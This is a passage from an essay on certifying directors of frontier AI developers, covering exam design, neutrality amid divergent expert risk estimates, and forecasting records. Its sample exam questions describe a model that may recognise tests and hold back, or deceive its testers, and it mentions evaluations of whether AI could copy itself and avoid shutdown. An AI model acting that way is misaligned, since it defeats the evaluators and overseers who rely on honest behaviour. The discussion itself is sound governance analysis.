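More of the director's work has known answers than one might expect in a field called "preparadigmatic". An examiner can show candidates an old evaluation that later testers overturned and ask what was wrong with it. Most specialists also agree on the answers to some questions about access to model weights and about who should check a safeguard. Such questions would cover much of technical understanding and risk management, although the examiner would need to replace the cases as models change.

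Even in the unsettled parts of the field, a candidate can get facts wrong. Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from secondary ones about what evidence exists and how prominent researchers interpret it. Experts disagree about whether a much more capable system would resist shutdown, but an examiner can check whether a candidate can describe the main arguments on each side in a way their supporters would accept.

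For the decision to release a model, and for the argument about the competitor, the examiner can mark only the quality of the reasoning, and a candidate can reason well but reach the wrong decision. The examiner can check whether the candidate noticed that the outside review was missing, separated the evidence from the managers' assumptions, and said what would change the decision. Assessors may be able to agree on these points even when they would vote differently. A trial of Navaie's scoring guide for safety research offers a little support for this. Across eight alignment papers, agreement between ratings reached a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But those ratings concerned how well researchers had documented and checked their claims, and Navaie says that a good score doesn't certify a system as safe.

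An examiner could use two exercises based on Kahneman and Klein's article. The first is a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. The examiner could ask a candidate to do this for a proposed release and see whether the candidate finds serious causes that the risk report left out. The second is to ask a question well outside the candidate's field. In Klein's experience, weather forecasters and engineers usually decline to judge matters they don't know, and a director who does the same is easier to trust on other questions.

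Written answers are no better than multiple-choice ones at showing whether a candidate will challenge others independently, so assessors would have to observe the candidate under pressure or question people who have done so.

Nobody can yet certify that a person has good instincts about which catastrophic risks to accept, or can predict the behaviour of much more capable AI systems. No one has had the feedback needed to develop these skills, and examiners have no correct answers to mark against. An examiner can still ask which test result would make a candidate more or less worried about such systems, and mark down anyone who can't name one.

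## Can a standard stay neutral when experts disagree about AI risk?

An examiner can favour one view of catastrophic risk without awarding marks for holding it, through the choice of topics, model answers and markers. This matters because some experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### How far apart the estimates are

Some of the most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They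 rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

If companies and governments took no additional measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" measures, those two risks stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%.

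"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, but it can also mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. So the experts did not necessarily see a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths from each of 18 causes. Some of them had also volunteered for the study, and the researchers accept that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

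The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a different panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave such an event, if it happens, a 25% chance of coming by 2031, or roughly 16% overall (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts gave a higher figure to dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. The comparison is rough because the 16% comes from medians and the Delphi figure is a mean.

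Experts' estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute's median expert saw a 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, assuming slow progress up to 2030. The estimate rose to 10% assuming rapid progress.

The best-known older figures come from a late 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published in leading AI venues. One random group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another random group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though this outcome can't be more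 likely than the first, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe (a million deaths, $100 billion or similar) by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
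| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Worried participants in a 2023 project | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Sceptics in the same project | The same event | Median 0.12% |

The Harvard figure is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had slightly changed the wording of the question, which can greatly affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. No examiner should expect candidates to know a single expert probability of catastrophe. But wording doesn't explain the last two rows of the table, because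 those participants answered the same question.

### Facts, the burden of proof and values

Those rows come from "Roots of Disagreement", an adversarial collaboration, meaning a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes it. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

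At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

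The worried group and the sceptics disagreed partly about facts. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But they differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

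Events could settle some of this disagreement, though slowly. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the institute's measure, learning whether one of the most informative of these events had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

The two groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the comments under the institute's summary, one reader argues that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they have no precedent. Another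 replies that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

Starting points matter so much because it takes strong evidence to close the gap between them. A probability of 0.12% is odds of 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would need evidence about 208 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one to reach 20%. A single model evaluation will rarely be that decisive. The same dispute appears in a boardroom when managers and the internal expert may accept every test result in the report, but the managers say that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous and the expert says that nobody has shown it to be safe.

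Disputes about values would remain even if people agreed on the facts and on who has to prove them. One example is the November 2026 argument about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

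Part of that argument concerned what people at Anthropic believe, which is a matter of fact. But some people would want humans to decide even if an AI system reliably made better decisions than any government, and no model evaluation could show that they were mistaken. An examiner who marks "humans must always have the final say" as correct is taking a side, even if most people would choose it.

### How an exam can favour an answer

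An examiner can bias a syllabus using only true statements. In a paragraph about the 2023 survey, for example, the examiner could accurately write that 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, or that 38% saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the 38% figure to support its claim of "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat.

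Critics object to both the survey's questions and how people use the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they use several wordings and report how these affect the answers. That is good practice for surveys, but an exam candidate usually sees only one wording.

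The choice of topics matters too. A syllabus that covers only the four risks in the EU code would leave out concentration of power, which the Delphi experts rated almost as severe as weapons. Directors trained on it might examine a model's knowledge of biology closely but never ask how much power their company was gaining.

Model answers can be wrong even when specialists write them. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a mistake in an earlier report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Panel members had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid", but the report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they were sure that progress would not be rapid. The institute corrected its wording. An examiner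 who made the same mistake in an answer key would mark down the candidates who had read the question most carefully.

The choice of examiners may have the largest effect. A typical marker recruited from the Harvard audience would think a catastrophe about as likely as not, while one recruited from the 2023 authors would put the chance at about 5%. A candidate who proposed releasing a model after one more week of testing might seem reckless to the first marker and overcautious to the second. The certifier could record each marker's own estimate, have several people mark the same answers, and check whether the more worried markers consistently gave lower marks to candidates who favoured release.

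### A bad question and a better one

Here is a question that contains most of these faults:

> Experts agree that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A new model has shown signs of deceiving its testers, but managers want to release it to keep up with a competitor. Explain why the board should delay the release. (10 marks)

The opening obscures how much experts differ about the probability, because "could" would be true even of a one-in-a-billion chance. The next sentence presents an interpretation of the test results as if it were one of them. Worst of all, "explain why" assumes the decision, so a candidate can't get any marks for an excellent argument for a limited release. A question that asked how the board could stop speculative fears from delaying a useful product would be just as bad.

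An examiner could repair it like this:

> A new model scored below the company's limit for biological weapons. In 6 of 200 test transcripts, it wrote that it might be in a test. An outside review is due in 12 days. Managers want to release the model now. They say that hospitals are waiting for it and that a competitor will release a similar one within weeks.
>
> (a) Give two explanations for the six transcripts, and say what each would mean for the score. (4 marks)
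>
> (b) Recommend release, release with conditions, delay or refusal. Then give the best argument against your recommendation. (4 marks)
>
> (c) Name a finding from the outside review that would change your recommendation, and explain why. (2 marks)

For part (a), a candidate might write that the model recognised the test and held back, so the score understates what it can do. Another might write that the model was repeating a phrase common in its training data, so the score may be sound. In part (b), markers award no points for the choice itself.

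Before using the question, the certifier could ask people who favour release and people who favour delay to write the best answers they can for their own side. Markers would then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If one side always scored lower, the marking scheme might be biased or that side might have the weaker case, so someone from that side should read the markers' reasons.

Even the revised question isn't perfectly neutral, because it assumes that six odd transcripts are worth a director's time. Some people who dismiss deception by AI models would disagree.

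### Four ways to handle the disagreement

The simplest option is to test only settled facts, such as what an evaluation measured or who may stop a release under the company's policy. Candidates could challenge a wrong mark by pointing to a document, and both those who are sceptical of AI risk and those who worry about it could sit the exam in good faith.

But leaving out everything unsettled would favour risks with a history. The Delphi researchers note that experts can base their estimates of cybercrime on past cases, but have no historical rate for misalignment or the concentration of power. An exam limited to established facts would therefore cover fraud in detail and loss of control only briefly, which is roughly what a sceptic would have chosen. It could also favour people who are more worried about AI, since those who knew more safety concepts in Field's survey tended to be more worried.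 And it would not test how directors act when there are no established facts to rely on.

A certifier could instead test whether candidates can summarise opposing views in terms that the people who hold them accept. "Roots of Disagreement" suggests that this is feasible, because both groups did it fairly well. Markers who hold a view are also good at noticing what a summary of it leaves out. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the worried participants' position omitted that group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. A director with this skill could explain the internal expert's objections to the chief executive in words the expert would endorse.

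The best objection is that somebody has to decide which views deserve a summary, and treating a mainstream view and a fringe one neutrally is itself a stance. If an examiner gives equal space to a position held by half the field and one held by a handful of people, candidates will reasonably conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. But leaving out the fringe position would shield whatever most experts currently believe from challenge.

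Surveys can help to separate mainstream views from fringe ones, but the result depends on whom the researchers ask. One in ten of the authors surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is too many to call fringe, while a much higher estimate was typical at the Harvard event. Mainstream opinion also changes. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in mid-2025 superforecasters most often expected AI's impact by 2040 to resemble that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often compared it to electricity. A certifier needs some rule for which views to include, and it could publish that rule and review it every year.

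Understanding the other side does not necessarily improve a decision. The participants in "Roots of Disagreement" understood each other but hardly changed their views. In "Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries", about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. If a director summarizes the other side well, an examiner should treat that as evidence that the director has listened, not that the director will vote well.

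The third possibility is to **test the process**, for example by asking what evidence would change a decision, as in part (c) of the repaired question. This suits a board because directors with very different estimates can still agree in advance on what to do if the outside reviewers get the model to give dangerous instructions. A candidate's answer also reveals something about their view of the risk. In "Roots of Disagreement", research on alignment mattered most to the worried group and demonstrations of harmful behaviour mattered most to the sceptics, and neither answer is wrong.

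However, an assessment process can favour one side's idea of proof. If markers accept only test results, they will penalise a candidate who thinks a theoretical argument is sometimes reason enough to stop. A clever candidate could also name evidence that will almost certainly never appear, or that would appear only after the harm. Markers could reduce this second problem by requiring evidence that the board could realistically obtain before the decision, but that would further disadvantage candidates who rely on theoretical arguments.

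Finally, a certifier could give up neutrality and defend an **openly precautionary standard**. The standard might state that when a release could plausibly contribute to mass deaths, managers must show that it is safe enough, and directors should not approve it merely because nobody has proved it dangerous. Its defenders could cite the Delphi researchers, who argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT Sloan describes the estimates as far above standard thresholds.

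Strict precautions could also appeal to the sceptics, many of whom regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. A 0.12% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to almost 10 million expected deaths, so a person can think catastrophe very unlikely and still want such precautions. That figure covers all AI until 2100, and one release would account for only part of it.

Opponents reply, with good reason, that a body certifying competence would be certifying an opinion about policy. Delay also does harm, including to the patients in those waiting hospitals. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster one and 35% a slower one. If a less careful competitor would step in, it isn't clear which choice is cautious. Any fixed limit, such as 10%, would depend on whose estimates the board used.

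The certifier could partly answer this objection by testing whether candidates can apply a precautionary rule, without requiring them to agree with it. Judges apply laws they dislike, and a director may have to apply a risk limit set by an earlier board. A sceptic could then pass by showing that a model exceeds the company's limit, and earn further marks by arguing that the limit is too strict.

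## Do forecasting records reveal good judgment about AI?

A certifier who doesn't want to favor one view of AI risk could score candidates on whether their predictions come true. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson has about an expert, and forecasting contests now produce many of them. A good record would show one part of judgment, the ability to put sensible probabilities on uncertain outcomes.

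### Scoring two directors

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) defines it as the gap between a probability forecast and what happened, with lower scores better. For each question, the gap is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average over all the questions. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

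Suppose Ana and Tom, two imaginary directors, answered five questions around the time of the invented release decision:

| Question | Ana | Tom | Outcome | Ana's squared error | Tom's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will outside reviewers get past the safeguards within 30 days? | 80% | 95% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Will the competitor release a comparable model within six weeks? | 30% | 90% | No | 0.09 | 0.81 |
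| Will the company's next model cross its cyber threshold? | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Will the company suffer a serious security breach this quarter? | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Will a second team's tests put the model over the biological threshold? | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.054** | **0.166** |

Tom was closer on four of the five questions, but his score is three times as bad because he believed the managers about the competitor. Without that question, he would have won easily, with a score of 0.004 against 0.045. The large penalty makes sense because a confident mistake about the competitor could have led the board to approve the release too early.

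Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they forecast 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they forecast 90%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated director calls 70% likely should happen. Five questions are far too few to measure this, and calibration alone isn't very useful. Two of the five events happened, so somebody who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the board tell which events were more likely.

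### What Tetlock's tournaments found

Philip Tetlock found that specialists were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and later looked for people who forecast well. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers in a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the team won easily, even against intelligence analysts. The size of its lead over the analysts is disputed because their forecasts came from an internal prediction market, which may have combined their opinions poorly. Tetlock and Mellers called the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams.

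The skill was fairly stable. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky. It was also partly teachable. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour on probability and common biases, and their Brier scores were roughly 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. This is encouraging for a certifier, since few of the credentials discussed so far are backed by any such evidence.

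Combining forecasts helped too. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. Some contests use an older formula that doubles every score, so scores from different contests may not be comparable. A board will probably forecast better if it asks each director separately for a probability and takes the median than if it asks only its most confident member.

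But these forecasters volunteered for fun, and they mostly answered questions that resolved within a year or two. A nominating committee can learn little from them about a retired general who has never made a numerical forecast.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts' judgment without waiting years for their forecasts to resolve. An analyst gives each expert a set of calibration questions, typically about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then scores the expert on how well the true values fit the stated ranges and on how narrow the ranges are. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, then uses the weights to combine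 everyone's answers to the questions that matter. An expert whose ranges fit badly enough can get a weight of zero.

On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once. An expert who misses six times is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 6,800 attempts. An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, but would then be given less weight for being uninformative.

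Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They calculated weights from most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted combinations beat simple averages in 26 of the 33 studies. So a short test can help identify whom to trust, at least on questions similar to those in the test.

An examiner could easily write calibration questions for directors about testing, such as how many hours testers needed to get past an earlier model's safeguards, or how much a model's score rose when a second team tried, but nobody can write them for catastrophes. If a director gives good ranges for testing hours, their judgment deserves some weight on whether the testers gave up too early. Giving it the same weight on the chance of losing control of a model assumes that skill at one task carries over to the other. Kahneman and Klein found that expertise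 is usually fractionated, meaning that people are skilled at some tasks in their field but not at others.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, was the largest attempt to find out whether good forecasters agree about catastrophe. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The experts remained more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

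The experts weren't a neutral sample. Commenters on the announcement, some of whom had taken part, note that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out.

By the time of the 2025 follow-up, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

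| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result, treated as a yes-or-no question, gives a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, which is better but still poor. A director with either view in 2022 would have planned for much weaker models than the board soon had to approve.

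By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Direct air capture removed only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither superforecasters nor experts, as individuals, beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A director who always predicted no change could also build a respectable record, but would be wrong when an important change came.

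Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, which is the tournament's most relevant result for a certifier. With only 38 questions, luck heavily affects individual scores, which could hide a real but modest correlation. Still, nobody can currently cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters are more worried about long-run risk, or less.

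Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. Sceptics may do this too. Someone who forecasts next year carefully because the forecast will be checked may be much less careful about 2100.

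More recent results confirm that a general forecasting record transfers poorly to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

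Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in another survey, the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. Half of those respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. They may have understood the technology better, or they may habitually predict rapid progress, which would make them look perceptive whenever progress is rapid. The 18 months are one such period rather than many independent tests, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

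### Changing one's mind in November 2026

Two updates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show how quickly a careful forecast can change. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, then gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

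Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, as predicting a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and calling for a pause. So at least one person who may have to approve a frontier model has recently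 made a forecast that could be tested soon.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their views too quickly. METR's report covers AI speeding up AI research, but not whether a system that excels at AI research would soon outperform experts at everything else, which many sceptics doubt.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had already moved towards later dates in 2025 and back again in early 2026. A nominating committee need not treat such revisions as a bad sign in themselves, because superforecasters change their minds when the facts change. But a rival who had given the speed-up at Anthropic a 20% chance, instead of 4%, would have 5-to-1 evidence of having the better model. That comparison depends on an estimate of the speed-up, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure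 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

An outsider can check how forecasters treat their own errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their best-known scenario and estimated that real progress had been about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. In November, they and their colleagues then published possible reasons why their model had gone wrong. A committee could similarly ask a candidate to describe an important forecast that failed and what the candidate changed afterwards.

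### How long a record would have to be

Small differences in forecasting skill take a very long time to show. Suppose one director's true average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. A gap of 0.02 isn't trivial, since *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports the same gap between superforecasters (0.081) and GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model (0.101).

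To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a certifier needs this many questions:

n = (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 780

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. A board whose directors answered 50 questions a year would need almost 16 years. The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about the same model are not independent, because one surprise about that model could affect all ten answers.

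Contest results often look more decisive than they are. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, announced that its forecasters had beaten the prediction market Polymarket on 16 Senate races, scoring 0.086 against 0.101 (lower is better). The gap is only 0.015, and the races are not 16 independent tests, because a national swing between the parties would affect all of them.

Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect. If a director is "95% sure" of 20 forecasts and eight turn out wrong, a well-calibrated person would have about a 3 in a million chance of doing that badly. So a certifier could use a few dozen forecasts to screen out grossly overconfident directors, but not to rank the rest.

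Even this doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic then gives a quiet year a 99% chance and the colleague gives it 90%, so each quiet year favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. Since 1.1ⁿ reaches 20 at n ≈ 31.4, the board would have to wait 32 quiet years for the evidence to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1.

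The four years or so in which frontier models have been in wide use favour the less worried colleague by about 1.5 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the worried colleague by 10 to 1, offsetting the evidence from about 24 quiet years, but it would come too late to help the board choose its directors. Like the earlier calculation about an insurer's clean record, this one assumes that the risk stays constant.

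### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, is a partial remedy for questions that can't be resolved in time to score the forecasts. The organiser rewards each forecaster for predicting the unseen median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, rather than waiting for the outcome. If everyone expects that group to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to work out the most defensible answer, because the other group will probably reach it too.

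The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of this approach, with bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' views well. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who predicted others' views best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

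People with typical opinions have an advantage in guessing typical opinions, whether or not those opinions are correct, so good reciprocal scores don't show that the lower estimates are right. On the Olympiad question, for example, a participant in 2022 who rightly thought AI would win gold by 2025 would have earned the best reciprocal score by putting down about 2%, the superforecasters' figure. A director who learned to answer that way would be useless as the lone dissenter on a board.

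It is safer to use forecasting to test whether directors understand other people's reasoning. Before the outside reviewers report, each director could predict what probability the reviewers will give to a serious failure of the safeguards, and would learn the answer within weeks. If a director is always surprised by the reviewers' estimates, the chair can ask whether the director doesn't understand their methods or knows something they don't.

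### Whose forecasts are they?

A forecasting record that a candidate built up at home may now reflect the skill of AI software rather than the candidate's own judgment. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals scored an average of 0.26 points more per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

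Several AI systems had also matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw and says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it also cited professional forecasters' large leads over AI systems on Metaculus, which have since almost disappeared.

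Whether or not bots can match the very best human forecasters, they are good enough to make an unsupervised test unreliable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents took five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. A candidate with no forecasting ability could copy a good bot's answers for a year and present an excellent Brier score. A supervised session would prevent this, but a candidate can answer perhaps 30 questions in an afternoon, far fewer than 780.

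A certifier could instead give every candidate the same AI-generated forecast and score only the changes they make to it. Directors will probably have such forecasts in their board papers anyway. If a candidate's changes usually make the forecast worse, the board would do better to use the original and consult that director on other matters. If the changes usually improve it, the candidate knows something the forecast left out and can explain it.

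### From a probability to a vote

No published study appears to have examined whether directors with better forecasting records make better decisions, and there are good reasons to expect only a weak connection. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* notes that tournament organisers write clear questions with definite answers, while real situations are messier. In the invented case, someone has to think of asking whether the testers gave up too early. Directors may also have to repeat an unwelcome probability to a chief executive who has just rejected it, which forecasting tournaments don't test.

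The board's own decisions also make directors' forecasts harder to score. If the board refuses a release, no one finds out whether it would have caused harm, so only directors whose warnings the board ignored would build up a record on that question.

The Brier score is also least sensitive where a director of a frontier developer most needs to be right. If a harmful release would be about 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the board should delay whenever the chance of harm is above roughly 1%. When the true chance is 2%, a director who says 2% would delay, while one who says 0.5% would approve. The 0.5% estimate worsens the average Brier score by only about 0.0002, roughly 1/90 of the gap that takes 780 questions to detect. Two directors could therefore have nearly identical records but vote in opposite ways on every such release.

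Two directors who both see a 2% chance that a release will cause mass deaths may still vote differently, because one thinks delay does more harm. Forecasting scores can't settle that disagreement about values, but a board can at least compare each director's vote with their own forecast. If a director writes down 2% before the meeting and then votes to release, the chair can ask how harmful a delay would have to be to justify that vote.

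## Can interviews, case exercises and simulations test a director's judgment?

A forecasting score does not measure how a director uses a probability in a board meeting. An assessor can test this by asking candidates about past decisions or by watching them make a new one. Employers have used both methods for decades to choose staff, and researchers have compared the scores with later job performance.

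### What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

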